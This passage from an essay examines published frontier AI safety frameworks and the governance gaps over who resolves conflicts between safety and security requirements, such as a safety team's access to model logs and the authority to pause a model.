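Leading developers make some of these decisions in advance in published safety frameworks. These set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability that could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that crosses a threshold needs both safeguards against misuse and security controls against theft. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has separate measures for security and deployment, as did Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before the company rewrote it in February 2026.

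OpenAI continues to use its thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities as the framework defines them.

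Pairing safety and security requirements is sensible because a model's safeguards depend on keeping its weights secure, but it doesn't settle what to do when a security control weakens a safeguard. Read literally, a framework that requires both before release delays the model until someone finds a redesign that satisfies both. That is a reasonable default for a model that could do irreversible harm. It doesn't help when staff are already using the model, because the decision about whether the safety team can access the logs can't wait until release.

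Who decides also matters. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The leaders could therefore settle a conflict between safety and security, but they are also responsible for releasing products on time.

Carlucci and colleagues looked for such arrangements across the industry. They used the three developers' frameworks, other public documents and current law to describe a typical developer, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the resulting description. The public documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but not who writes the policy those controls enforce. They identify someone who can expand a model's use inside the company before an audit, but no one who can narrow it. They also identify no one with the authority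 to pause or restrict a model. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have assigned these powers without disclosing it.

Outsiders can therefore learn that a developer restricts access to its logs, but not who would decide if the safety team asked for more access. Johnson and colleagues' framework suggests that a developer should be able to show that someone has the authority to manage conflicts between safety and security, and that issues get resolved within a fixed time. A developer could publish a short rule that names a person outside both teams to decide, sets a deadline, and requires written reasons that either team can take to the board. The deadline is as important as the name, because an unanswered request for access has the same effect as a refusal.
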